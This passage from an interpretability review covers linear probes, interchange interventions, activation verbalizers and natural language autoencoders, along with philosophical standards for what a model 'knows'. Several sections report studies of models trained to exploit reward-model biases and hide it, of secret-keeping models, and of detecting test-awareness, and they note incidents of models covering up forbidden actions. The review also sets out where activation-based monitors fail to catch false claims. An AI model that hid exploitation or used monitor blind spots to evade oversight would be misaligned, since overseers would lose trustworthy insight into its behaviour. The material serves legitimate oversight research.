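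A probe on these differences identified the digit in new kinds of question 79% to 88% of the time, on average, in three models and 92% to 97% of the time in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified it only 12% to 27% of the time, where chance is 10%. With more than 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 52%, on a model where the comparison within families reached 86%. The digit was therefore present, but its effect was small compared with the other differences between prompts. The method with families shows only that a value is present, and it can't decode a single new prompt because it needs all ten versions.

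A successful probe is also weak evidence that the model has computed something. Every word or number that Shalev Merin varied, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, left a trace at the last token, so a probe that predicts *b* may be computing *b* from traces of the numbers in the question.

To separate these possibilities, Shalev Merin first measures how well a linear probe can predict the value from separate codes for each input digit. A probe on activations that hold only copies of the digits can't beat this score, so a higher score means the network has combined the digits somehow, though not necessarily by adding them.

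The next test changes the operation in the question from addition to subtraction and checks whether the activations change from representing the sum to representing the difference. Jin and Rinard did something similar when they changed the meaning of their robot's commands. Shalev Merin's first version of this test compared probe accuracies, and it failed on a case with a known answer. One token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote *b*, linear probes could predict *b*, but they could also predict four random functions of the same two digits 99% to 100% of the time. Linear probes have the same problem with a few random units, but here it occurred in a trained language model. Shalev Merin therefore compared how much of the variation in the activations each function explains.

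The last test is a clamp, a swap limited to the directions that seem to represent the value. Before clamping, Shalev Merin removes any part of these directions that also carries copies of the input digits. In one version of the task, the clamp changed the *b* that the model wrote in 30% of pairs when the copies were left in, but in only 2% after they were removed. Most of the apparent effect of *b* came from swapping copies of the digits used to compute it, as when we swapped *a* and *b* together in network A.

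The clamp can find a value that a model uses but never writes. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that a given city is in. Clamping the country's directions at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing all the activations there had no effect on the answer up to layer 20. The country was therefore decodable in both places, but the model used it only at the city's name.

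In a harder case, the model Ouro-1.4B solved word problems of the form *a* + *b* − *c* without writing *a* + *b*. Just before the last digit of the answer, the activations only weakly tracked whether the problem required addition or subtraction. In addition problems, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and the difference explained 0.4%. In subtraction problems, these figures were 0.1% and 0.8%. Clamping the sum changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Shalev Merin considers this too weak to settle whether the model uses the sum. The model may not have computed the sum as a separate step, because *a* + *b* is also the answer plus *c*. It might have found the answer in another way, and the activations might hold a mixture of the answer and *c*.

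On the task of Kudo and colleagues, Shalev Merin's clearest results come from prompts that require Qwen2.5-7B to answer without written reasoning. The problems were paired so that both had the same answer but different values of *b*, such as 1 + 5 and 3 + 3. The intervention replaced all of one problem's activations with the other's, at every layer, for the five tokens between the equation for *b* and the token just before the answer. If those tokens carried *b* forward, the first problem would now get the answer 1 + 3 = 4, which is wrong for both problems.

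This happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the token for one of the digits that determine *b* gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method can detect an effect. The model therefore doesn't seem to work out *b* at its equation and carry it forward by itself. This fits the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues, but their probe could not have shown it, because the probe identified *b* up to 58% of the time at the last token of the prompt, even though the answer did not depend on the activations there.

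When the two problems in a pair had different answers, replacing the five tokens produced the other problem's answer in 8% of cases. The model may therefore weakly encode the answer itself, mostly at the equals sign just before it. When the model did write out its reasoning, the tests didn't show whether it had computed *b* beforehand.

### The final answer or the next word

A probe can also pick up a value that the model is about to write but has not chosen as its answer. While a model works through several possible answers, it mentions some that it will reject. Just before it names one of them, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. An experimenter who finds a candidate answer in the activations might therefore mistake the next word for the model's chosen answer.

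Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer. They took the activations from reasoning puzzles, at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in texts where it had not yet named the right one. On Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time (chance is 23.4%), while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance (18.6%). Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7% for the next mention and 24.0% for the final answer.

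The final answer became decodable in these texts only shortly before the model wrote it. The probe on Qwen3.5-4B was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% accurate four tokens before, and 85.7% accurate one token before.

The order reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions after reasoning for longer. At positions where the next option the model would mention differed from its final answer, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 points, and the probe for the next mention beat it by 23.0 points. The final answer was decodable even before the model had referred to any option by letter. The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and choice of positions, so Han and colleagues can't identify the cause of the reversal.

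The second experiment also gives some evidence that the probe didn't solve the questions itself. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A probe that had learned to find correct answers would have predicted the correct one more often. But the probe might still have inferred the model's answer from the direction of the reasoning so far, so this result doesn't show that the model had already computed its answer.

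Han and colleagues also tried an interchange intervention on the puzzles. They took the activations from just before the model mentioned one candidate and inserted them just before its mention of another. The model then named the first candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the activations came from a random position in the same text, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. Han and colleagues treat this as exploratory and note that activations from just before a word are bound to influence that word.

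### Accurate probes that fail to steer

If a probe has found a value that the model uses, we might expect to control the model by changing its activations along the probe's direction. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a logic problem from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.758. When the model answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe gave the correct attempt the higher score 74% of the time. But steering the model along directions from such probes did not improve its answers. A language model that read only the text of the reasoning predicted success about as well, so much of what the probe detected may also be in the text and need not be a judgement that the model makes and acts on.

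In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition, where the correct intermediate values are known. Linear probes recovered the carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B with similar accuracy at every layer. Dalton then tried to make the model continue as if a carry had changed, using problems where this would affect only one digit. For example, if a column contains 3 and 4, an incoming carry changes the result from 7 to 8 and leaves the other columns unchanged. An intervention succeeded only if it changed that digit correctly and preserved the rest.

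Steering along the probes' directions failed. Distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs on an early version of the model and 12.5% on the final version. Replacing all of one layer's activations at the eight tokens before the calculation did not produce it in any of 64 pairs.

These failures don't prove that the model ignores carries. Dalton points out that the model may represent them nonlinearly or spread them over many places, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong layers and tokens. A failed intervention is more informative when the same method has succeeded on a value the model is known to use, as Shalev Merin's clamp did with countries. Han and colleagues made a similar check when they tried to steer a model's final answer. Their method had no effect in 400 attempts even just before the model wrote the answer, so they drew no conclusion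 from its failure elsewhere.

The accuracy of Dalton's probes doesn't prove that the model computes carries either. A column produces a carry when its two digits and any incoming carry add up to at least 10. If the activations represent each digit by its size, a linear probe can add the digits and apply this threshold itself.

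## When a language model describes activations, is it reading them or answering from its own knowledge?

A linear probe can add two digits by itself, and a language model can also translate and name the country a city is in. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary language. A researcher can ask about a new property by writing a new question instead of training a new probe. But a correct answer may come from the activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

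### How verbalizers work

The experimenter runs the model under study, called the target, on a text and records its activations. The verbalizer, which usually starts as a copy of the target, then gets a prompt containing a question and some placeholder tokens. As the verbalizer processes this prompt, the experimenter inserts the recorded activations at the placeholders.

Some methods, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, use the copy without further training. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained verbalizers specifically for this task, which they named LatentQA. They recorded activations from conversations in which the assistant was instructed, for example, to act like a pirate. The verbalizers learned to answer questions about these conversations, such as what tone the assistant takes.

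Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider range of questions. Where the verbalizer's own activation at a placeholder is *h* and the target's activation is *v*, they compute

new activation = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The added vector is always as long as *h*, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without adjustment.

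Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. Some came from Pan and colleagues, and others were yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In a third task, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The two sets never overlap, so Karvonen and colleagues reason that the oracle must use information in the activations. This stops the oracle from ignoring the activations, but it can still draw its own conclusions from them, because a good guess about how a text continues lowers the loss whether the target model or the oracle worked it out.

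Natural language autoencoders don't need questions or labelled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. A verbalizer describes a single activation *h* in a few hundred words, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*. Training minimizes the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a better reconstruction.

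During training, the share of variance in the activations that the reconstructions explained rose from 30–40% to 60–80%. It started at that level because both models had first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. A verbalizer therefore begins by imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

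### Answers that don't need the activations

Suppose the target processes the word "Lyon" and, at some layer, its activations identify the city but not the country. A verbalizer has learned from pretraining that Lyon is in France, and description length doesn't count that knowledge. When asked for the country, the verbalizer can recover the city's name from the activations and answer "France". It would give the same answer if the target had represented the country.

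Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if we can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested whether a benchmark from earlier studies of verbalizers requires any. The questions ask, for example, for the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete named in the text. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without activations. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

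| Question | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79 | 31 | 82 |
| Food's country | 45 | 21 | 58 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 41 | 59 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 73 | 76 |
| Product's company | 67 | 32 | 67 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 28 | 43 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 64 |

On average, the trained verbalizer did no better than the copy that saw only the text. With Ministral-8B, it scored 61% against the copy's 68%. With Llama, it did better on both questions about athletes, but the scoring may have helped, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and verbalizers tend to answer more briefly than ordinary chat models.

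Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations preserve enough of the text to make this possible. They trained a model on 8.8 million other passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. This two-step method also averaged 64%. When they reconstructed the text from a single token's activations, the average was at most about 30%.

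The results show that a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and answering as any language model would, but not that it does. Low selectivity similarly shows that a probe could succeed by memorizing. If a verbalizer does work this way, it behaves like a human simulator, a reporter that answers with what a human would believe from the visible evidence.

The verbalizer still has to get something from the activations. Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to answer questions about Llama's activations. Ministral had learned many of the facts, but its accuracy was between 0% and 20% on the six types of question. A verbalizer that has learned which currency each country uses still needs the activations to identify which country the text is about.

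### Facts that only the target knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the verbalizer had never seen. They invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then gave the verbalizer the target's activations and asked it about the people.

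There were three versions of the data. In the first, the facts fit the names, so that anyone could guess some of them from stereotypes. In the second, the experimenters shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, the facts themselves were made up too, so nobody could guess them. These are averages over the six kinds of fact, in percent:

| Facts | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
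|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 15.2 | 22.7 | 32.7 |
| Shuffled | 1.2 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fit the names and 3% after the facts were shuffled. When it received activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts more often than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games after shuffling, but it makes one guess per layer of the verbalizer, and there are few popular sports to choose from.

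The zeros in the last row are less conclusive than they look. A verbalizer may be unable to produce a made-up word it has never seen, even if the activations identify it. The target may also retrieve a person's favourite food only when asked about it, in which case the activations would not contain it.

Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer made-up facts as well, this time about 200 people, with at most ten possible answers to each question. When the target had learned the same facts, the trained verbalizer averaged 24%, about the same as a linear probe on the activations (25%). When the target had never seen any of these people, a verbalizer that only reads would have scored zero, but the trained verbalizer scored 27%, and Patchscopes went from 35% to 37%. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses from a short list, but the verbalizer also learned that list in training.

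Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this study with better results for their oracles. They built their own dataset of 100 people with shuffled facts and gave the target model only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. The oracles were trained on activations from the original model, before it was trained on these facts, so their own training could not have supplied the answers. Oracles trained on the full range of tasks answered about 14% of the questions correctly on three open models, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly.

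These accuracies are low, but it is unclear how much higher they could be. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, yet did little better than chance when asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly.

Their main evidence comes from models that Cywiński and colleagues built to keep secrets. In the game Taboo, the target gives clues to a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the prompt or the target's fine-tuning data, so the target has to infer it from clues during training. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The secret must have come from the activations, because neither the text nor the oracle's own weights could have supplied it.

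But the activations might contain only associations with the word, such as "night sky" and "tides". The oracle can then infer "moon" itself, since language models are good at solving clues. The target has probably represented the word here, because it had to give clues to it, but the oracle's answer alone doesn't show this.

The oracle also outperformed earlier internal methods, 59% to 52%, on models that follow secret instructions. This is weaker evidence of privileged information, because the prompt contains those instructions encoded in base64. An oracle could in principle recover the encoded text from the activations and decode it.

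In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. Because both models processed the same text, the subtraction should remove most of what depends only on the text. Some of the fine-tuned models had trained on bad medical advice, others on risky financial advice or dangerous sports. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, the score for correctly naming the area of the bad advice. A specialized method scored the same, but it needed tuning for each task.

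### Three controls

A verbalizer's correct answer can have three sources. It may follow from the question alone, if one answer is much more likely than the others. The verbalizer may recover the text and apply its own knowledge. Or the target may have represented the answer. Three controls help to separate these cases:

| Source of the answer | Text instead of activations | Activations from a different text | Same text, target with different knowledge |
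|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Recovered text and the verbalizer's knowledge | Same answer | Answer changes | Same answer |
| Answer represented by the target | Answer may differ | Answer changes | Answer changes |

The first control is an input-only baseline, a model that sees only the text. If it does as well as the verbalizer, the benchmark gives no evidence of privileged information. The verbalizer might still have read its answers from the activations, because a baseline that knows the capital of France, for example, can give the same answer without seeing them.

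The second control keeps the question but swaps in activations from another text, to detect whether the verbalizer bases its answer on the question's wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers to answer questions, simple rewordings changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. They therefore give more weight to unprompted descriptions, such as one mentioning that a user seems to be Russian, because no question suggested the idea.

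The third control is the most informative and requires facts that only the target has. The experiments with invented people, secret words and activation differences all use some form of it. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would respond differently, then checking whether the verbalizer switches to the target's response when it receives the target's activations.

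An answer can pass all three controls even if the target never computed it. Suppose the target has learned that an invented person comes from Peru, and we ask the verbalizer for the capital of that person's country. A model that sees only the text can't answer. If we swap in activations from a target that learned "Kenya" instead, the answer changes from "Lima" to "Nairobi". But the verbalizer may have read the country from the activations and supplied the capital itself, just as an MLP probe can compute *a* XOR *b* from two stored bits. The controls show that the answer depends on information only the target had, but they don't show which model derived the capital from the country.

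### Descriptions with invented details

Autoencoders seem less prone to this problem because the verbalizer receives one activation instead of a whole text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes it less able to make further inferences. Li and colleagues got lower scores with text reconstructed from a single token, which fits this idea, although they also show that one token's activations can reveal a good deal about the text.

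The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a description for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The researchers had a language model extract claims from the descriptions and check them against the text. General themes were right more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Training made the descriptions more informative on tests with known answers but did not lower the rate of false claims.

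The reconstructor is of limited use for finding the errors. Deleting a true claim from a description led to a worse reconstruction, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) examined this weakness in one published autoencoder. The experiment used the autoencoder's reconstructor to turn two competing descriptions into activations, then picked the description whose activation was closer to the target's real one. This method picked the correct description in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false. With 35 tests of the second kind and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hardly distinguishable from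 the 50% expected by chance.

A description can identify its activation among many others and still be unreliable about what the activation contains. Denamganaï traces this to the training objective, which rewards a reconstruction for being close to one activation and never compares a true description with a false one. If changing a king's name in the description barely changes the reconstruction, training barely penalizes the verbalizer for inventing the name.

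The comparison treats the verbalizer's own description as correct, even though such descriptions may already contain false claims. It also tests only claims about the conversation. Claims about what a model plans or suspects matter more for oversight, but nobody can check those against the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked some of these claims in other ways. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about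 half the time, and adding a direction for "mouse" could also have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

A second intervention avoids this objection. The model had to give an odd number, but its system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The experimenters took the description of the activations at the end of the reward rule and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". The resulting change in activations made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was brittle, and the experiment did not replicate on the public version.

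It is harder to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic never raised the share of flagged transcripts and often lowered it.

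The results would look much the same if the verbalizer recognized the tests itself. It is a fine-tuned copy of Claude Opus 4.6, and some of its descriptions name the benchmark a problem comes from. More realistic wording would make a test harder for both the verbalizer and the target to recognize. The flagged share rose when the experimenters added a direction for "this is a test" to the target's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction when it is present, but not that the target represented a suspicion of being tested in the original runs.

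The verbalizer's own knowledge also makes one successful audit harder to interpret. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents that could read an autoencoder's descriptions found this root cause without access to the target's training data. Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

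The autoencoder's training texts did not include the documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held traces of them. Its description of the study could have come from the activations or from those weights. An auditor who wants to know what the target was trained on can use the description in either case. To find out whether the target was representing the study at that moment, we could run the same verbalizer on activations from a model that was not trained on the documents. Some indirect evidence suggests that the activations matter. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced descriptions that often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and earlier work had found features for reward-model bias only in the middle of the network.

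### Oracles that leave things out

Verbalizers can also fail to report what the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected an oracle to become better at reading a particular model if it trained on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", and trained oracles on the activations of different copies. In the clearest case, these were the results:

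| Oracle trained on | Names the secret word (%) | Names the word or something close to it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A copy with a different secret | 71 | 86 |
| A copy with the same secret | 35 | 51 |

The oracle was worst at naming the word that had been present throughout its training. This may be because the word didn't affect the right answers to the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva found that linear probes could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, and that the oracle suppressed it in its middle-to-late layers. The effect was smaller for targets that had learned to refuse all requests for the secret, and every oracle did worse on those targets.

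Probes also identified the word almost perfectly from the targets' activations, but Bersia and Gaintseva point out that each word had its own set of fine-tuned copies, and that the same copies appeared in the training and test data. A probe might have learned to recognize the copy instead of the word. But the original oracle could get the word from the same activations, so even without the probes, the fall from 94% to 35% is evidence that a target can represent a concept that an oracle doesn't mention.

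Likewise, only part of the original oracle's high score is due to reading a hidden word. In one condition, the oracle received activations from responses in which the target gave a hint, and it named the word 93% of the time. A person who read the hint might also have guessed the word. But the oracle still did well when cooperative targets wrote uninformative text, which contains no clues.

### Checks on the target and use in monitoring

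In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to write example texts that produce activations in the same direction as a given one, instead of describing it. The texts are easier to verify than descriptions because anyone can run the target model on them and measure the match. On Qwen3.6-27B, they matched held-out activations better than texts found by searching a corpus or the output of a natural language autoencoder. A close match confirms that a text has a similar effect on the target model, but the researcher still has to work out which property of the text is responsible.

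Developers already use verbalizers despite these problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on them partly because newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

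A monitor can work whichever model recognizes the misbehaviour. But Lindsey also describes investigations of incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, so a verbalizer that supplies its own interpretation could mislead investigators.

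## Does a model know an answer that must still be worked out from its activations?

A verbalizer that finds Lyon in a model's activations may infer "France" on its own. Whether the model knew that the text was about France then depends on what we mean by knowing. We could mean that the activations merely carry the information (presence), that they hold the answer in a ready-to-use form (storage), that the answer follows quickly from what they hold (derivability), or that the fact helps shape what the model does (use). In many of the cases that matter for probes and reporters, a model meets some of these standards but not others.

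### Presence

Mutual information measures the presence of information, which is far too weak a standard for knowledge. By this standard, a message encrypted with RSA would count as knowing its plaintext, and a printed text would count as knowing everything that anyone could work out from it.

Ordinary objects raise the same problem. Suppose a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and records its location in memory. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case, where single photons leave tiny marks. If we repeated this many times with the object in different places, the marks might carry a lot of information about the object's location, but the computer can use only the record in memory.

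One reply is that many other things also mark the surface of the case, and without knowing about them we can't tell which marks came from the object, just as *a* XOR *b* alone gives no information about *a* if *b* is an unknown coin toss. This lowers the estimate of how much information the case carries about the object, but even without the noise we would deny that the case knows anything, because it does nothing with its marks. Another reply accepts that the case knows, at the level of its atoms, where the object is. Knowledge then means the same as information, and we still need a word for what the memory has and the case lacks.

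### Storage

Kirsh (1990) argues in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* that the less a system has to compute to extract a piece of information, the more explicitly it represents that information. The numeral "5" gives a number directly. Most readers have to work out that "the fifth root of 3,125" is the same number, and "the 17th root of 762,939,453,125" takes them even longer. Someone who has memorized the powers of 5 would recognize it at once, so explicitness depends on the user as well as on the representation.

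V-information depends on the observer in the same way. But when we ask what a model knows, the relevant observer is the model itself. If a model stores two numbers but its later layers can't multiply, their product isn't explicit for that model, even if a verbalizer can easily work it out.

A strict version of this standard counts information as explicit only if the system can retrieve it in constant time, or a fixed number of steps. That seems too strict. Written sentences are a standard example of explicit representation, but this version would exclude nearly all sentences of a natural language, because longer or more complicated sentences take more work to understand.

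*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) contrasts views like Kirsh's with the classical view of the philosophers Fodor and Pylyshyn, who require a distinct physical symbol for whatever a system explicitly represents. Neural networks often have no such symbols, because one unit can take part in many representations. Let *v* be *a* XOR *b*, and suppose network B stored *a* + *v*, *b* + *v* and *a* + *b* instead of *a*, *b* and *v*. No single activation would hold *v*, but a unit in the next layer could compute it with one weighted sum, by adding the first two values, subtracting the third and halving the result. Retrieving *v* would therefore take about as much computation as before, even though *v* no longer had its own symbol. This suggests that, for neural networks, the amount of computation needed to retrieve a value is a better guide to whether it is explicitly represented than the presence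 of a distinct symbol.

### Derivability

People seem to know many things that they haven't stored. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, fewer than 11 and so on, but surely hasn't stored a separate sentence for each number. Many philosophers therefore distinguish explicit beliefs, which the mind stores, from implicit beliefs, which it doesn't. Daniel Dennett suggested that a belief is implicit if we can swiftly derive it from explicit ones.

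It is hard to say how swift the derivation has to be. The line between explicit and implicit beliefs may be sharp, because the mind either has stored a sentence or hasn't. But swiftness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what people implicitly believe and what they could derive but don't believe. Most people who know the rules of arithmetic can derive that 391 is 17 times 23, but few would say they already believed it.

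The mind may instead store something more like a map. A map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than 9 planets and also fewer than 10, without a separate entry for each fact. Network activations may also be more like a map than a list of sentences. If so, it is harder to say which facts a network has stored and which only follow from what it has stored, because we can read many facts off the same map with slightly different amounts of effort.

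Philosophers also distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, from dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when they aren't active. Someone who finds plaid ties hideous still finds them hideous while thinking about something else. A language model can similarly hold a fact in its weights without retrieving it, as the target models may have done with the invented people's favourite foods. Failing to find a fact in the activations is therefore evidence about what the model is representing during that run, but only weak evidence about what it has learned.

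### Use

Under the remaining standard, whether a model knows a fact depends on what the model does with it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed this standard at the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which studies how to get honest answers from a model that understands more than people can check. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a plan allows a thief to tamper with the camera and take the diamond, the predictor correctly predicts a video in which the diamond looks safe, because its computation somehow reflects the tampering. A reporter then has to use the predictor's activations to say whether the diamond is really there.

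Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows a fact, though they don't formally define knowledge. The fact must matter for the model's predictions, and some feature of the model's computation must correlate reliably with it. That correlation must also be part of why the predictions are good, including on the input in question. Christiano summarizes this by saying that a model knows the value of *X* if it behaves differently depending on *X* in order to get a lower loss. The model doesn't have to be able to report or reflect on this dependence.

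This standard requires more than a successful intervention, which shows only that later layers depend on something. It also helps interpret the earlier example of a program with a security hole. If the model wrote tests that carefully avoided the hole, and would have written different ones for safe code, then the hole affected its behaviour. That would be good evidence that the model knew about the hole, whether or not any probe could find a variable for "insecure".

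A fact can shape behaviour without being stored. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes a program that diagnoses electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the power supply must be working, but nothing in the program's memory has to record this because the information lies in the point the program has reached. Cummins would not call this knowledge, since he reserves the word for representations that a system can use as premises in reasoning and revise in light of evidence. By Christiano's standard, the program does seem to know that the power supply works, because it would have acted differently if the supply were faulty, and acting differently in the two cases helps it find faults.

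In another of his examples, someone gives directions to a house using only left turns, right turns and numbers of houses to count. The directions reliably lead to the right place, but without a map nobody can work out the address from them, or even tell whether two such sets of directions from the same starting point lead to the same house. A network's activations could work like this if their effect depends on the weights of later layers. A decoder that sees only the activations would then have to learn from its own training data what those layers do.

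The standard can also count too much as knowledge. Suppose network A outputs *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*, and its later layers start by computing *b* XOR *c*. The network never computes *a* XOR *b*. But for any fixed *c*, its output changes exactly when *a* XOR *b* changes, and it must do so to be correct. By the short version of the standard, the network therefore knows *a* XOR *b*. We could require some feature of the computation to correspond to *a* XOR *b*, but then we would have to decide which functions of the activations count as features. Researchers face the same choice when they restrict alignment maps.

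### Counting people in a room of atoms

Christiano and colleagues also imagine a predictor that models the world in terms of low-level physics, and a reporter that has to use the predictor to determine how many people are in a room. Suppose this predictor represents the position of every atom but has no variable for the number of people.

The information is present because the positions of the atoms determine how many people there are, apart from borderline cases such as someone standing in the doorway. But no activation stores the number, and the predictor treats an atom in a person just like an atom in a chair when it computes the next step.

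Whether the number is quickly derivable depends on what we compare the work with. A room with a few people in it contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms, and a computer that examined 10¹⁸ atoms per second would need more than 300 years to get through them once. But a predictor that updates every atom once per simulated femtosecond, a typical step in simulations of molecules, goes through all the atoms 10¹⁵ times for each second it simulates, so a single pass is a tiny fraction of the predictor's work.

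A clever decoder would also take shortcuts. If the room is 50 cubic metres, a grid of points one centimetre apart has only 50 million points, and the density of matter around each point would probably be enough to pick out bodies. So how quickly a decoder can work out the number from the activations also depends on its skill.

By the standard of use, the predictor probably knows how many people there are. One more person would reflect light into the camera and change the video, and the predictor gets the video right because its atoms include those of every visible person. But we might also say that it uses only the atoms and that "person" is our own summary of them. A simple swap couldn't test this, because changing only the number of people means rearranging an enormous number of values in just the right way.

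This case makes it hard to strictly separate reading an answer from computing it. If the predictor kept a list of the people in the room, the reporter would only have to count the entries. If the predictor listed objects instead, the reporter would first have to pick out the people. Given a list of molecules, the reporter would also have to find the objects, and given a list of atoms, it would have to find the molecules too. The reporter does more work each time, but none of these changes turns reading into computing, since even a linear probe that copies one stored bit multiplies and adds.

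Christiano and colleagues therefore allow the reporter to compute. In one of their examples, people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The reporter they want, which they call a direct translator, goes through the points, finds the diamond and checks which description fits. It may do a lot of computation, but it starts from the predictor's own representation of what happened.

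What the reporter adds to that picture may therefore matter more than how much it computes. A reporter that counts people from atoms has to supply the meaning of "person", while a verbalizer that gets from Lyon to France supplies a fact about the world that the model may not have represented. The distinction isn't sharp, since a reporter also needs a fact about the world, the location of the border, to report that the diamond is "out of the country". But it explains why counting people seems closer to translation than naming the country does, even though counting takes far more computation.

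### A predictor that never needed the answer

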